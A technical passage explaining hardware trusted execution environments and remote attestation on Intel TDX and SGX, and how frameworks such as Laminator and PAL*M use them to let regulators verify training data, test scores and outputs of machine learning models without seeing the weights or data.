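# Hardware-based attestation of properties of large generative models

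## Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

Hardware-based attestation lets someone who holds a machine learning model prove a fact about it without handing the model over. The relevant computation (a training run, a test, a single answer) runs inside a protected part of a processor, and the processor produces a short signed record of which program ran there. Anyone with the chip maker's public certificate can check the signature. The technique comes from cloud computing, where customers wanted evidence of what was running on machines they had rented. Among machine learning models, it first worked on small classifiers, and *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended it to large language models.

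Suppose a company announces that it fine-tuned its language model (trained an existing model further on a narrower body of text) on a licensed dataset, and that the result scores 71% on a standard test. A regulator wants proof of both claims. The company will not release the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, because they are its main asset, and the licence forbids it to share the dataset. This situation is plausible. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act as one of several emerging regulations that require models to meet conditions on accuracy, training procedure and the origin of data. The company is called the prover and the regulator the verifier, though an auditor or a customer could also be the verifier.

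### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-384, which Intel's hardware uses for the purposes described below, produces a 48-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same hash, and there is no practical way to recover the contents of a large dataset from its hash. So if the company publishes the hash of its training data, and the licensor gets the same hash from its own copy, the regulator knows that the two datasets are identical without having read either.

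A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs data with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that a holder of the private key signed exactly that data.

Hashes and signatures together still don't solve the regulator's problem. The company can hash the licensed dataset, train on something else, and put a valid signature on a false statement that links the hash to the model. The regulator needs a signing key that the company cannot use at will and that can be used only to sign accurate records of what ran. Chip makers put such a key in the processor.

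### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read every program's memory. On a cloud machine, the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, can read the operating system's memory too. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this by using hardware to isolate a program, so that outside software cannot read what is inside the environment and cannot alter it without being detected.

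*Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes how Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) keep a TEE's data in clear text only inside the processor package. Before the data go out to main memory, the processor encrypts them with a random key that it generates for that one TEE and never releases. Outside software that reads the memory gets zeros. If outside software writes to the memory, it changes the contents but also clears an ownership bit attached to that small stretch of memory. When the TEE next reads that stretch, the hardware flags the data as poisoned and the TEE shuts down. An optional 28-bit checksum catches changes made directly in the memory chips.

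The smaller of the two kinds of TEE is the enclave, such as Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which holds part of one application. The developer has to split the program into trusted and untrusted parts and adapt the trusted part to the enclave's restrictions. *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) gives this rewriting as a main reason why cloud users never widely adopted enclaves. Limited memory used to be the other obstacle. According to Intel, enclaves on its server chips had at most 256 MB of protected memory before the third generation of Xeon Scalable processors, because the chip protected that memory with a hash tree that depended on on-die structures. A language model with eight billion parameters, at two bytes each, needs 16 GB, about sixty times as much. Intel has since replaced the tree with a different encryption scheme and raised the limit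 to 512 GB per processor socket, or 1 TB on a two-socket machine, though some chips offer only 64 or 128 GB.

So a fairly large model would now fit in an enclave, in theory. The rewriting is still necessary, and speed is still a problem. Large models need GPUs, and Chantasantitam and colleagues note that sending work from a TEE to an ordinary GPU adds a lot of overhead and loses the integrity guarantee without additional mechanisms.

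A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a trusted execution environment that holds a whole virtual machine, including its firmware, operating system and applications. Intel calls its CVMs trust domains. Applications, such as a training script written for an ordinary Linux server, run in a CVM without changes. The hypervisor and the virtual machine's firmware and kernel do need changes, most of which the chip makers supply. Misono and colleagues tested CVMs with up to 256 GB of memory.

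| Technology | Encloses | Protected memory | Enforces the isolation | Needs rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one application | 256 MB at most on older Xeons, up to 512 GB per socket on newer ones | The processor | The application |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Main memory that the host assigns | The TDX module, Intel-signed software in a special processor mode | Hypervisor, guest firmware, guest kernel |
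| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Main memory that the host assigns | The AMD Secure Processor, a separate Arm-based core on the chip | Hypervisor, guest firmware, guest kernel |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine | Main memory, moved page by page into a protected "realm" | A monitor that runs at the highest privilege level | Hypervisor, guest firmware, guest kernel |

Running a full operating system inside the TEE is convenient, but it puts millions of lines of code there, all of which must be sound for the result to mean anything.

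### Remote attestation on Intel TDX

A regulator can rely on a TEE's isolation only if they can verify that the TEE exists. Remote attestation lets a machine prove to a remote party which software it has loaded. On TDX, this process begins when the trust domain starts up.

An untrusted hypervisor builds the trust domain by loading its initial memory one page at a time. It can load any page, but each one changes a record kept by the TDX module, which sits between the hypervisor and the trust domain. The module hashes each page's address, then its contents in blocks of 256 bytes, and combines the results into a register called MRTD. After the last initial page is loaded, the register can no longer change. Its final value is a measurement, which is a hash that represents a piece of code, data or configuration.

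MRTD normally covers only the virtual firmware, the first program to run. Four further registers (RTMR0 to RTMR3) take in what comes later. They start at zero, and software in the trust domain can change them in only one way:

RTMR_new = SHA-384(RTMR_old ‖ value)

where ‖ means that the two strings stand end to end. The final value therefore depends on every item and on the order of the items, and no later program can erase an earlier entry. By convention the firmware records its configuration in RTMR0, and the kernel, its boot parameters and its start-up disk in RTMR1. The operating system and the applications use the other two.

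The convention matters because the hardware does not enforce it. Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg's *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing* divides attestation into levels, from the TEE hardware through the firmware and the kernel to the operating system and applications. A verifier who checks only the first level knows that the TEE is genuine but not what is in it. The company's training script and the libraries it calls are at the top level, so a regulator who stops at the firmware learns almost nothing about the fine-tuning. One remedy is to put these files on a read-only disk verified with a hash tree, which a standard Linux tool can do. If the tree's top hash is among the measured boot parameters, the measurement covers every file on the disk.

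Once the measurements are in place, a program in the trust domain can request a report by calling the TDX module and passing it 64 bytes of the program's choice. The processor combines those bytes with the measurements and the version numbers of its own security components, then adds a message authentication code (MAC), a checksum that requires the same secret key to create and to check. The key never leaves the processor, so only the same machine can check the report, and a regulator elsewhere cannot.

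The quoting enclave therefore converts the report into a signed quote. This small SGX enclave, which Intel writes and signs, runs on the same host but outside the trust domain. It has the processor check the MAC, which proves that the report originated on this machine, and then signs the report with a private attestation key. The quote passes through the hypervisor, which can drop or garble it but cannot alter it without invalidating the signature. In the common format that Intel (2023) specifies, the signature covers a 48-byte header and a 584-byte body, regardless of the model's size.

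A verifier can trust the attestation key because a chain of signatures links it to Intel. The quoting enclave generates the key on the machine and presents the public half to a second Intel enclave. This second enclave derives a provisioning certification key, which is specific to the processor and its patch level, and uses it to sign a statement containing a hash of the attestation key. Intel, which has registered the machine beforehand, issues a certificate for the provisioning certification key. The verifier uses Intel's root certificate to check the provisioning certification key, then uses that key to check the attestation key, and the attestation key to check the quote. The verifier also consults Intel's lists of revoked keys and its record of current patch levels. According to Intel's guide to deploying TDX, this supporting material expires 30 days after download.

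AMD's process is shorter than Intel's because its Secure Processor signs the report directly with a key unique to each chip. Certificates link that key to AMD's root key through an intermediate key. A February 2026 patch on the Linux kernel mailing list describes Intel's move from SGX-based attestation toward DICE, an industry standard in which each layer of firmware uses a measurement of the next layer to derive that layer's key. Intel published a specification for a quoting extension to the TDX module the same month, and *Enable DICE-based TDX Quoting Extension* (Xu, 2026) proposes the Linux code to use it. The signer would change, but the verifier would still check a chain of certificates and compare measurements.

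At this point the regulator knows that some program ran in a genuine trust domain on a patched processor. Intel's verification library stops there and leaves the contents of the quote body to the verifier. The verifier has to compare each measurement with the value it expects, called a reference value, which it gets from a party it trusts. This comparison is the step people are most likely to skimp on. The verifier also has to check a debug flag, because in debug mode the host can read the trust domain's memory and processor state, which makes the quote worthless.

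Reference values are hard to establish because a 48-byte hash doesn't reveal which program it represents. Someone has to publish the source code together with a build process that always yields a bit-for-bit identical binary, so that a reviewer can read the source, build it and arrive at the same hash. When Scopelliti and colleagues examined AMD-based CVMs at popular cloud providers, they found that customers could verify many of the steps only in part, often because the provider supplied proprietary components. Customers have to trust the supplier's reference value for a closed component because they can't reproduce it themselves. *RFC 9334*, the reference architecture for remote attestation from the IETF, an internet standards body, separates the role of reference value provider from that of the manufacturer that vouches for the hardware, though one organisation may fill both. When a regulator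 is checking a company's claim, that company should not be the reference value provider.

### The report field and the nonce

Each time the program requests a quote, the only part of the quote it can choose freely is the 64 bytes it passes in, which Intel calls REPORTDATA. One simple use of these bytes is to hold a nonce, a random number that the verifier picks and sends with its request. If the signed quote contains the nonce, it must have been created after the request. Without a nonce, the company could run a program that works as the company claims, keep the quote, and present it again months later after swapping the model.

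A nonce does not stop a company from relaying the regulator's request from a doctored machine to an unaltered one and returning the unaltered machine's quote. Cheng and colleagues explain that, to prevent this, a program in the trust domain generates a fresh key pair and puts a hash of the public key in the field. The verifier then uses that key to open an encrypted connection, and only the trust domain that produced the quote can be at the other end.

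Sixty-four bytes hold no dataset and no model, but they do hold a hash of any list of things. In simplified form, a program that fine-tunes and tests a model could set

REPORTDATA = SHA-512(nonce ‖ hash of dataset ‖ hash of model ‖ score)

since SHA-512 gives exactly 64 bytes. The company sends the list along with the quote, and the regulator recomputes the hash and checks that it matches. The regulator sees two hashes and a number, and the data and weights stay where they are.

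The hardware does not check these bytes. If the program writes a score of 99% that it never measured, the quoting enclave still signs the quote. A verifier can therefore trust the field only as far as it trusts the code that filled it, which is identified by the measurements in the same quote.

### Who the opponent is

The usual threat model for TEEs assumes a strong opponent who controls the boot firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor, the disk, the attached devices and the network. The opponent can also interrupt the trust domain at any instant and feed it false device data. The model assumes that the processor, its firmware and, on TDX, the Intel software used to produce the quote all work as designed. Intel publishes the source code of the TDX module, but Cheng and colleagues point out that customers still have to trust that the version Intel signed matches the published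 code.

The threat model excludes denial of service, since the host can always decline to run the trust domain. It also excludes side channels, where secrets leak through timing, power use or patterns of memory access, so the software inside the trust domain has to defend against them. The documents differ somewhat on physical attacks. According to Intel's 2020 white paper on TDX, the technology offers some protection against people who tamper with memory chips but none against those who restore an old copy of the chips' contents. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks altogether, including swapped GPUs and devices spliced into the memory bus.

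Chip makers designed TEEs and remote attestation for a customer who rents a machine in the cloud, writes the software that runs on it and does not trust the cloud provider. A company that wants to prove something to a regulator is in a different position. It controls the software, may well own the machine too, and is the party under suspicion. The standard model treats the software inside the TEE as trustworthy because it belongs to the customer, but the regulator has no reason to trust that software and can rely only on reference values.

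Physical access is a harder problem. The IETF document notes that possessing a device makes a number of attacks possible, so an owner may reasonably trust a machine on its own premises and distrust one on somebody else's. For a regulator, the machine is always on somebody else's premises. Ruling out physical attacks is a mild assumption about a big cloud provider with little to gain from cheating one tenant, but a much stronger one about a company that owns the server and wants the certificate. Denial of service matters less than usual because a company that stops its own run gets no evidence from it, although it could stop only the runs it dislikes.

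### From a valid quote to a claim about a model

The regulator needs six premises to conclude from a valid attestation quote that the model was trained on the licensed dataset and scores 71%. Any one of them can be false even when every signature is valid.

1. The hardware is genuine and its signing key is still secret. Whoever extracts one attestation key can sign quotes for trust domains that never existed.
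2. The measured code is the right code. A match with the reference value shows that the program is the one a reviewer read. Whether it really trains on the same data that it hashes depends on how well the reviewer read it.
3. The inputs are the ones the company names. A hash identifies a file, but it takes the licensor, or someone else with a copy, to confirm that the file is the licensed dataset.
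4. The protection extends to the GPU. A TDX quote by itself describes the processor's side of the machine, while most of the arithmetic in a large model happens on a GPU, which has to supply signed evidence of its own.
5. Nothing interfered after launch. The registers record what the software loaded. An attacker who exploits a bug in the running operating system can leave them exactly as they were.
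6. The computed quantity means what the claim says. If the test questions were in the training data, 71% is a correct calculation and a poor guide to what the model can do.

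## From attesting software to attesting a property: the case of small classifiers

Remote attestation identifies the software on a machine, but the regulator wants to know about a training set and a test score. A program's hash doesn't contain this information, so the verifier also needs a link from the program to the claim. In 2004, computer scientists worked out what such a link requires for ordinary PCs.

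### Properties and configurations

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry alliance, had specified a security chip that signs a chain of hashes covering a PC's firmware, boot loader and operating system. Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, pointed out that almost everyone who asks for those hashes wants to know how the machine will behave, not exactly what software it runs. A film distributor that wants to send films only to machines that enforce its copying rules would have to assess every operating system at every patch level. In practice it would approve a few mainstream systems and shut out people who use Linux. The hashes also give an attacker an exact inventory of the machine's software, and they change with every update, even when the behaviour that matters stays the same.

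Their alternative was to attest properties. A property, in their definition, describes an aspect of a platform's behaviour with respect to some requirement, for instance that it strictly separates processes from each other. Many configurations can share one property. Ideally the hardware would work out a configuration's properties by itself, but Sadeghi and Stüble thought this difficult, if not impossible. They had a trusted third party evaluate the configuration and sign a property certificate:

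certificate = Sign_third party(S, P)

where S is the hash of the configuration and P is the property. The machine's chip signs S, the certificate links S to P, and a verifier who trusts both signers can conclude that the machine has property P. Remote attestation stops at S.

*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to machine learning, where the property belongs to a model, its training data or a single answer rather than to the computer. This changes what the third party can certify. An evaluator can establish in advance that an operating system separates processes, but not that a model which doesn't exist yet will score 71%. The evaluator can instead certify that a program measures scores correctly. The certificate then links a hash to a procedure, which produces the value when it runs.

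A company could also make its claims without special hardware. Google, Hugging Face (a large public repository of models) and others use model cards, which are short documents that describe a model's intended use, training, and test results. They also use datasheets, which describe datasets in the same way. The provider writes these documents, so they are only as reliable as the provider. Hugging Face also has a stronger version, in which the provider sends the model to a trusted certifier that computes some of the metrics and signs the card. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues object in *LAMINATOR* (2024) that a certifier can't do this for a dataset that the provider may not disclose. The certifier also can't confirm how the provider trained the model, or which model produced a particular answer after deployment.

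| Evidence | Who vouches for the claim | Who sees the model and data, besides the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | The provider | Nobody |
| Certifier's signature | The certifier that ran the test | The certifier |
| Remote attestation | The chip maker, but only for which software is present | Nobody |
| Property attestation | The chip maker for which software ran, and a reviewer for what that software measures | Nobody |

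### How Laminator produces an attestation

Duddu and colleagues built Laminator, the first framework for attesting properties of machine learning models with trusted hardware, and published it at CODASPY 2025, an ACM security conference. Laminator runs on Intel SGX. Its central part is the measurer, a Python script inside an enclave that hashes an operation's inputs, runs the operation, hashes the outputs and requests a quote.

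Gramine, a library operating system, stands in for Linux inside the enclave and runs unmodified Python programs, so the developer doesn't have to split the application by hand. The developer writes a manifest listing the files the enclave needs. Gramine's build tools hash the files marked as trusted, including the measurer and the machine learning library PyTorch, and incorporate the result into MRENCLAVE, the enclave's measurement.

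Different measurers give four kinds of enclave:

| Enclave | Inputs | Result | What the signature binds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Training data | Distribution of an attribute, such as the share of women | Dataset and distribution |
| Training | Training data, model architecture, training settings | A trained model | Model, architecture, dataset and settings |
| Metric | Model, test data | Accuracy, fairness or robustness | Model, test data and score |
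| Inference | Model, one input | One output | Model, input and output |

Duddu and colleagues write each attestation in a common form with up to four parts: the inputs, the computation, the output and an assertion, which is the statement that must hold for the enclave to sign. The accuracy attestation needs three of them:

Input: model M, test dataset D
Output: score A and Sign("AccAtt", h(M), h(D), A)
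Assertion: A = (number of records (x, y) in D for which M(x) = y) / N

Here h is a hash function, y is the correct label for x, and N is the number of records. The signature covers the two hashes, the score, and a label for the type of attestation. To attest fairness, the metric enclave uses a different formula, such as the difference between two groups in how often the model gives them a negative result. To attest robustness, the enclave first makes and hashes a test set of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead the model. It then measures the model's accuracy on that set.

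The company controls the disk that holds the inputs, so if the measurer hashed a file and PyTorch then read it from the disk again, the company could swap the file in between. Laminator prevents this with a wrapper around Python's function for opening files. The wrapper copies the file into protected memory, hashing it on the way in, and PyTorch uses that copy. For a directory of many files, the measurer checks each file against a list of hashes, and the hash of the list stands for the whole directory.

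When the operation ends, the measurer writes the result as a fragment of a model card in JSON and identifies the model by the hash of its file. A hash of the fragment goes into the part of the quote that the program can fill with arbitrary data.

### Templates, certificates and cards

Because a company could write an enclave that outputs whatever it likes, the verifier keeps a template for every enclave measurement that it accepts. A simplified template for the accuracy enclave might be:

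{"metric": "accuracy", "model": null, "dataset": null, "value": null}

A null matches any value, while fixed text must match exactly. An enclave with this template can report any accuracy for any model, but it can't report fairness. The verifier rejects fragments from enclaves that have no template. Duddu and colleagues have an endorser choose the templates and certify which properties each enclave may attest. The endorser acts as Sadeghi and Stüble's third party, and a template is in effect a property certificate with blanks in it. The prototype hard-codes the templates into the verifier.

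No measurer can establish where data came from, whether the people in it gave consent, or whether a test suits its purpose, because no computation on a file can show these facts. Laminator relies instead on external certificates, which are ordinary statements signed by an organisation that the verifier trusts. In the running example, the licensor would sign one for the licensed dataset.

The verifier joins attestations and certificates wherever the same hash appears in both. With lower-case letters for hashes, and invented numbers:

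- external certificate: t is the standard test set
- dataset enclave: 48% of the records in d describe women
- training enclave: training on d produced model m
- metric enclave: m scores 81% on t
- inference enclave: m produced output o from input i

Together, these show that output o came from a model with 81% accuracy on the standard test, and that 48% of the records in its training data describe women. The verifier merges all fragments about one model into a single model card, in the format Hugging Face already uses. Duddu and colleagues add a new type of card, the inference card, for facts about one output, and call all three types property cards.

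The chain breaks if two files differ by a single byte. Asokan notes in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* that developers typically preprocess their data before training. The hash in the training attestation may then differ from the hash in the distribution attestation, although most people would say both describe the same dataset. The later system PAL\*M also attests the preprocessing step.

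### What the experiments found

Duddu and colleagues tested Laminator on a server with an Intel Xeon Silver 4514Y processor and 512 GB of memory. They trained a smaller (S) and a larger (L) classifier on each of three standard datasets. CENSUS contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. UTKFACE contains 23,705 small photographs of faces, used to predict whether the person is under 30. IMDB contains 50,000 film reviews, used to predict whether a review is positive.

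The paper defines overhead as the time for hashing and signing, divided by the time for everything else. Everything else also runs inside the enclave, so the figures leave out any time SGX itself adds. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's timings.

| Model | Parameters | Training run | Overhead, training | Overhead, accuracy test | Overhead, one inference with a hardware quote | Overhead, one inference with a software key |
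|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CENSUS-S | 12,290 | 11 s | 0.32% | 0.35% | 3955% | 117% |
| CENSUS-L | 308,482 | 12 s | 0.21% | 0.31% | 369% | 83% |
| UTKFACE-S | 9,227,010 | 5.2 h | under 0.01% | 0.17% | 40% | 30% |
| UTKFACE-L | 14,724,162 | 10.7 h | under 0.01% | 0.09% | 36% | 29% |
| IMDB-S | 920,385 | 30 h | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 55% | 20% |
| IMDB-L | 1,973,057 | 59 h | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 44% | 17% |

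Producing a quote takes about 17 to 32 milliseconds, whatever the size of the model. Hashing takes longer for larger inputs, from 6 milliseconds for the 2 MB of CENSUS training data to 1.1 seconds for the 100 MB of UTKFACE images. The 50 MB of film reviews took only a tenth of a second, perhaps because they don't consist of thousands of separate image files. Both steps take negligible time compared with a long job, adding 0.12 seconds to the 59-hour training run. Attesting a data distribution had an overhead of 0.36% for CENSUS and 2.05% for UTKFACE.

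The relative overhead is higher for a single inference because it involves so little work. The smallest model needs 0.75 ms to load, compute and store an answer, and the quote takes 29 ms. The published overheads range from 39.6% to 3955%, but two of the figures are wrong. For the larger UTKFACE and IMDB models, the paper gives 55% and 82%, which are the larger model's overhead divided by the smaller model's running time. Dividing by the larger model's own running time gives 36% and 44%.

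Duddu and colleagues propose two remedies. The enclave can answer a batch of inputs from one client and attest them together. Alternatively, it can generate a signing key when it starts, have the hardware attest the public half once, and sign each answer in software. The paper lists the overhead with such a key as 0.17 to 1.17 in a row labelled as percentages, but these figures are ratios. For the smallest model, the overhead is 0.88 milliseconds on 0.75 milliseconds of work, or 117%. The correct range is 17% to 117%, so the key does not fully solve the problem. Asokan and Duddu repeat the mistaken percentages in later slides, *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware*.

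The software key helps least with the UTKFACE models, because the enclave hashes the whole model again for each answer, which takes longer than producing the quote. Hashing accounts for 63 of the 91 milliseconds of overhead on the smaller model. An enclave that kept the model in protected memory could hash it once. Even then, the software signature would take 4.4 milliseconds, compared with 5.8 for computing the answer.

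### Why the design stops at small models

Laminator runs everything, including training, on the CPU inside an enclave. IMDB-L is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text one word at a time. It has just under two million parameters and 50 MB of training data, and five passes over the data took 59 hours. A language model with eight billion parameters is about 4,000 times as large. Training time isn't simply proportional to the number of parameters (UTKFACE-L has seven times as many as IMDB-L and finished in 11 hours), but by any plausible estimate a CPU would be too slow to train the larger model.

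Most of the 59 hours is probably due to training a neural network without a GPU rather than to SGX itself. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording where models come from, cites an experiment by Chrapek and colleagues with a system for fine-tuning language models. For models such as Llama 2, the overhead stayed below 10% in both SGX and TDX.

Laminator's design doesn't work once a GPU is added, because the enclave's quote doesn't cover the GPU. Laminator also hashes each file once, as it copies the file into protected memory. This doesn't suit training software for language models, which usually leaves the dataset on disk and fetches records in random order. Chantasantitam and colleagues built PAL\*M on confidential virtual machines to overcome both limits.

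### A hard case: differential privacy

Duddu and colleagues say that Laminator can attest any property that a developer can express in Python. One of their examples is training with differential privacy, a method that limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. A randomised training procedure F is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if

P(F(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(F(D′) ∈ S) + δ

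for every set S of possible results and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. With small ε and δ, an observer who sees the finished model can hardly tell whether that person's record was in the data. Training code usually achieves this by capping each record's influence on the model and adding random noise.

The metric enclave can compute accuracy directly because accuracy depends on one model and one test set. Differential privacy is a claim about every possible pair of datasets, so the training enclave, which sees only one dataset, cannot establish it by measuring the run. The enclave can attest only that a certain program ran. The guarantee has to come from a mathematical proof about the method and a correct implementation of that method. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that attestation confirms only the use of differentially private training, not the correctness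 of the implementation or the guarantee.

The distinction between attesting software and attesting a property matters because the code is often wrong. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb et al., 2026) audited 12 open-source differential privacy libraries and found 13 violations. Its tool runs an algorithm on two datasets that differ in one record, using the same random numbers. On the second run, it replays the output that each noise-adding step produced on the first. Any remaining difference outside the inputs to those steps means private data have leaked into code that should not depend on them. The tool also checks whether the inputs to the noise-adding steps differ by more than the library assumes.

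One violation was in Opacus, a widely used library for differentially private training in PyTorch. Opacus sets the expected batch size from the exact number of records in the dataset. That number is itself private under the definition Opacus uses, where neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed record. According to Cebere and colleagues, this is a violation for small datasets, and somebody had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier. Another violation, in MOSTLY AI's engine for generating synthetic data, is worse for a verifier. The engine can use its privacy budget twice on the same column but count it once, so the real loss is 2ε while the software reports ε. An enclave running that engine would still produce matching hashes and a valid signature for ε.

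An audit like this can't certify the remaining code either. Cebere and colleagues found nothing wrong with the differentially private training code in JAX Privacy, but they stress that a clean result covers only the datasets and execution paths they tried.

### Who reviews the measurer

The regulator therefore depends on the endorser as much as on Intel. Laminator lets a provider write a measurer for a new property and submit it for certification. This makes the system flexible, but somebody other than the provider has to read the code, including any library that can affect the result, as the privacy bugs show.

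The endorser has to confirm that the measurer trains on the bytes it hashes and on nothing else, and that the label accurately describes the quantity it computes. The endorser also has to check Gramine's manifest, because besides trusted files it can list "allowed" files, which the enclave reads without an integrity check. If the program opened one of these without going through Laminator's hashing wrapper, the company could feed in data that the quote wouldn't reflect. The attestation contains only a hash of the training settings, so a regulator can't tell ε = 2 from ε = 2000 unless the company discloses the settings file or the measurer copies the value onto the card.

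If the endorser does all this well, the regulator knows that the model with a given hash correctly answers 71% of the questions in a given file, because that is what the program counts. The regulator also knows that training on the file the licensor identified produced this model. Both conclusions assume that nobody altered the model in memory after the measurer hashed it, an attack that *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) discusses. If the company claims differential privacy, the regulator knows only that a reviewed implementation ran with known settings, and the privacy guarantee depends on the quality of the proof and the review.

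The review also has to be repeated when the software changes. A security patch to PyTorch changes the enclave's measurement, so the endorser has to certify the new version. Sadeghi and Stüble complained about the same problem with configurations, although here it falls on one endorser instead of every verifier. They also considered bugs found in certified software, where the third party must revoke the certificate and verifiers must learn of it. Short validity periods are the simple solution, but Sadeghi and Stüble call them unsatisfying. With hard-coded templates, as in Laminator's prototype, revocation means updating every verifier.

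If an endorser revokes a training enclave's certificate because of a faulty privacy library, the old quotes remain valid. They still show that this version of the library trained this model on this dataset, but they no longer support the conclusion that the training was differentially private. Because the quotes identify the exact enclave, the regulator can find every other attested model trained in it. An ordinary model card with the words "trained with differential privacy" would not make that possible.

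## Which properties of a language model can be attested

Laminator covers a classifier from its training data to a single answer, but a language model usually passes through more stages. A company starts with a model someone else trained, cleans its own text and splits it into tokens (the word fragments the model reads), fine-tunes the model, compresses it, and serves it in long conversations. Each stage produces new files, so the hash a regulator saw at one stage may not appear at the next.

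PAL\*M is the first framework with attestations for all these stages. Chantasantitam and colleagues posted the paper in January 2026 and later added a formal verification of the protocol. Duddu, a co-author, lists the paper as under submission. Chantasantitam's master's thesis from August 2026, *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, presents the same design.

Datasets left on disk and work done on a GPU stopped Laminator. The paper identifies a third problem, which is that nobody had defined what an attestation of fine-tuning or of a chat session should assert, or how to assert it without exposing the model and the data.

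PAL\*M uses a multiset hash for the records on disk, so their order doesn't affect the result. For the GPU, it uses a signed token that describes the GPU's firmware and security mode. But what a regulator learns from a valid quote depends on how the attested properties are defined, and hardware can't supply those definitions.

### The eight definitions

Each definition specifies an operation's inputs and outputs, the relation that should hold between them, and the hashes included in the evidence. The paper calls the results "proof of training", "proof of evaluation" and so on, although none is a mathematical proof.

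| Attestation | Inputs | Output | Relation | Hashes in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Dataset D | Dataset D′ | D′ = PreProc(D) | D, D′ |
| Attribute distribution | Dataset D | Distribution A | A = Dist(D) | D, A |
| Measurement binding | Dataset D | h(D) and MSH(D) | Both hashes come from D | h(h(D) ‖ MSH(D)) |
| Training | Architecture, dataset D, settings T, tokenizer K | Model M | M = Train(architecture, D, T, K) | All four inputs, M |
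| Weight optimisation | Model M, K, T, type of optimisation; optionally an adapter and a dataset | Model M′ | M′ = Opt(M, K, T, adapter, dataset) | All inputs used, M′ |
| Evaluation | M, K, test set | Score | Score comes from Eval(M, K, test set) | All three inputs, score |
| Single inference | Query q, M, K | Response r | r = M(K(q)) | q, M, K, r |
| Session inference | Query q, M, K | Response r, history H | r = M(K(H without its last pair ‖ q)) | q, M, K, r, H |

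Here h is an ordinary hash and MSH is the multiset hash. For datasets, the measurer uses whichever hash suits how the program reads the data. Any operation that uses a GPU adds the GPU's token to the evidence.

Preprocessing covers the steps between a raw dataset and training, such as tokenising, truncating, joining short texts and removing corrupted records. The evidence contains hashes of the raw dataset D and the processed dataset D′, but no hash of the preprocessing program or its options, so the regulator has to identify the program from the measured image of the trust domain. If the program reads its options from an unmeasured file, the quote shows that a reviewed program turned D into D′, but not what its options made it remove.

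Attribute distribution is harder to measure in text than in a table. Asokan cites a recital of the EU's AI Act under which datasets for a high-risk system should have appropriate statistical properties regarding the people the system is meant for. Laminator's measurer can count the entries in the sex column of its census data, but running text has no such column. Chantasantitam and colleagues give word length and word frequency as examples of what PAL\*M can measure in text, but neither is much use to a regulator worried about bias. A measurer could use a second model to guess whom each passage describes, but the attested share of women would then be only as accurate as the guesses.

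Measurement binding shows that two different hashes come from the same dataset. It is needed because a licensor will probably publish an ordinary hash, while training from disk produces a multiset hash, and neither hash can be computed from the other. The trust domain reads the dataset, computes both hashes, and attests the pair. The regulator receives the two hashes, concatenates them, hashes the result, and compares it with the evidence.

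Unlike Laminator's, the training attestation includes the tokenizer, which turns text into numbers for the model to process. The same weights behave differently with a different tokenizer, so a company that could swap tokenizers unnoticed could map the words of a test question to other words without changing the model file.

Weight optimisation covers any change to a model after training, including fine-tuning, quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory) and pruning (removing weights that matter little). The trust domain takes the type of optimisation as an input and uses it to pick the function from a fixed list. Fine-tuning also takes a dataset and may start from an adapter, a small set of extra weights that attaches to a model without changing the original ones.

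The optional dataset also matters for quantisation. The paper treats its quantisation test as having no dataset, but the test uses Activation-aware Weight Quantization, which runs sample text through the model to select which weights to protect. The sample affects the result, so a careful measurer would hash it.

Evaluation has the same form as in Laminator, with the tokenizer added. The definition does not include test settings, such as the number of worked examples before each question, so these also have to be part of the measured code.

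### Answers and conversations

A single-inference attestation binds one response to one query, one model and one tokenizer. In a chat, the response can also depend on earlier turns, so the session attestation hashes the list of all queries and responses up to and including the current pair. A verifier who has the transcript can check that it is complete.

The definition counts the history as an output. That makes sense only if the trust domain itself keeps the transcript, because a company that supplied the transcript could insert replies the model never gave.

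Neither definition of inference includes the sampling settings, which control how random the answers are, or the hidden instructions that many providers place before the user's input. Taken literally, the formula r = M(K(q)) is false for a service that adds such instructions, unless q includes them. In Asokan's slides, the hashed parameters of session inference also include a "configuration", which would help if it contains both the settings and the instructions.

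Hashing also does little to hide a value that has few possibilities. A score between 0.00% and 100.00% has only 10,001 possible values, so anyone with its hash can find the score by trying them all. This is harmless if the company wants to publish the score anyway, but the same method could expose a patient's yes-or-no answer from a medical chatbot. The usual fix is to add a secret random value before hashing, which the PAL\*M definitions don't do.

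### From the request to the verifier's check

In ordinary remote attestation, the verifier sends a nonce and the machine responds. This doesn't suit claims about models, because nobody can repeat a long training run for each verifier. The run may finish months before a regulator asks about it, and a customer or a court may want the same evidence a year later. Asokan adds that third parties may need to check compliance before any official verification takes place.

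PAL\*M therefore separates the party that requests the operation, called the initiator, from the parties that check the evidence. In the running example, the initiator could be an auditing firm. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe the protocol as follows:

1. The hypervisor loads the PAL\*M image into a trust domain, and the TDX module measures the image.
2. The initiator sends the name of the operation, a challenge and the inputs. For large files it can name a repository, or tell the company to use a model or dataset of its own.
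3. The company's software saves the request and inputs to disk.
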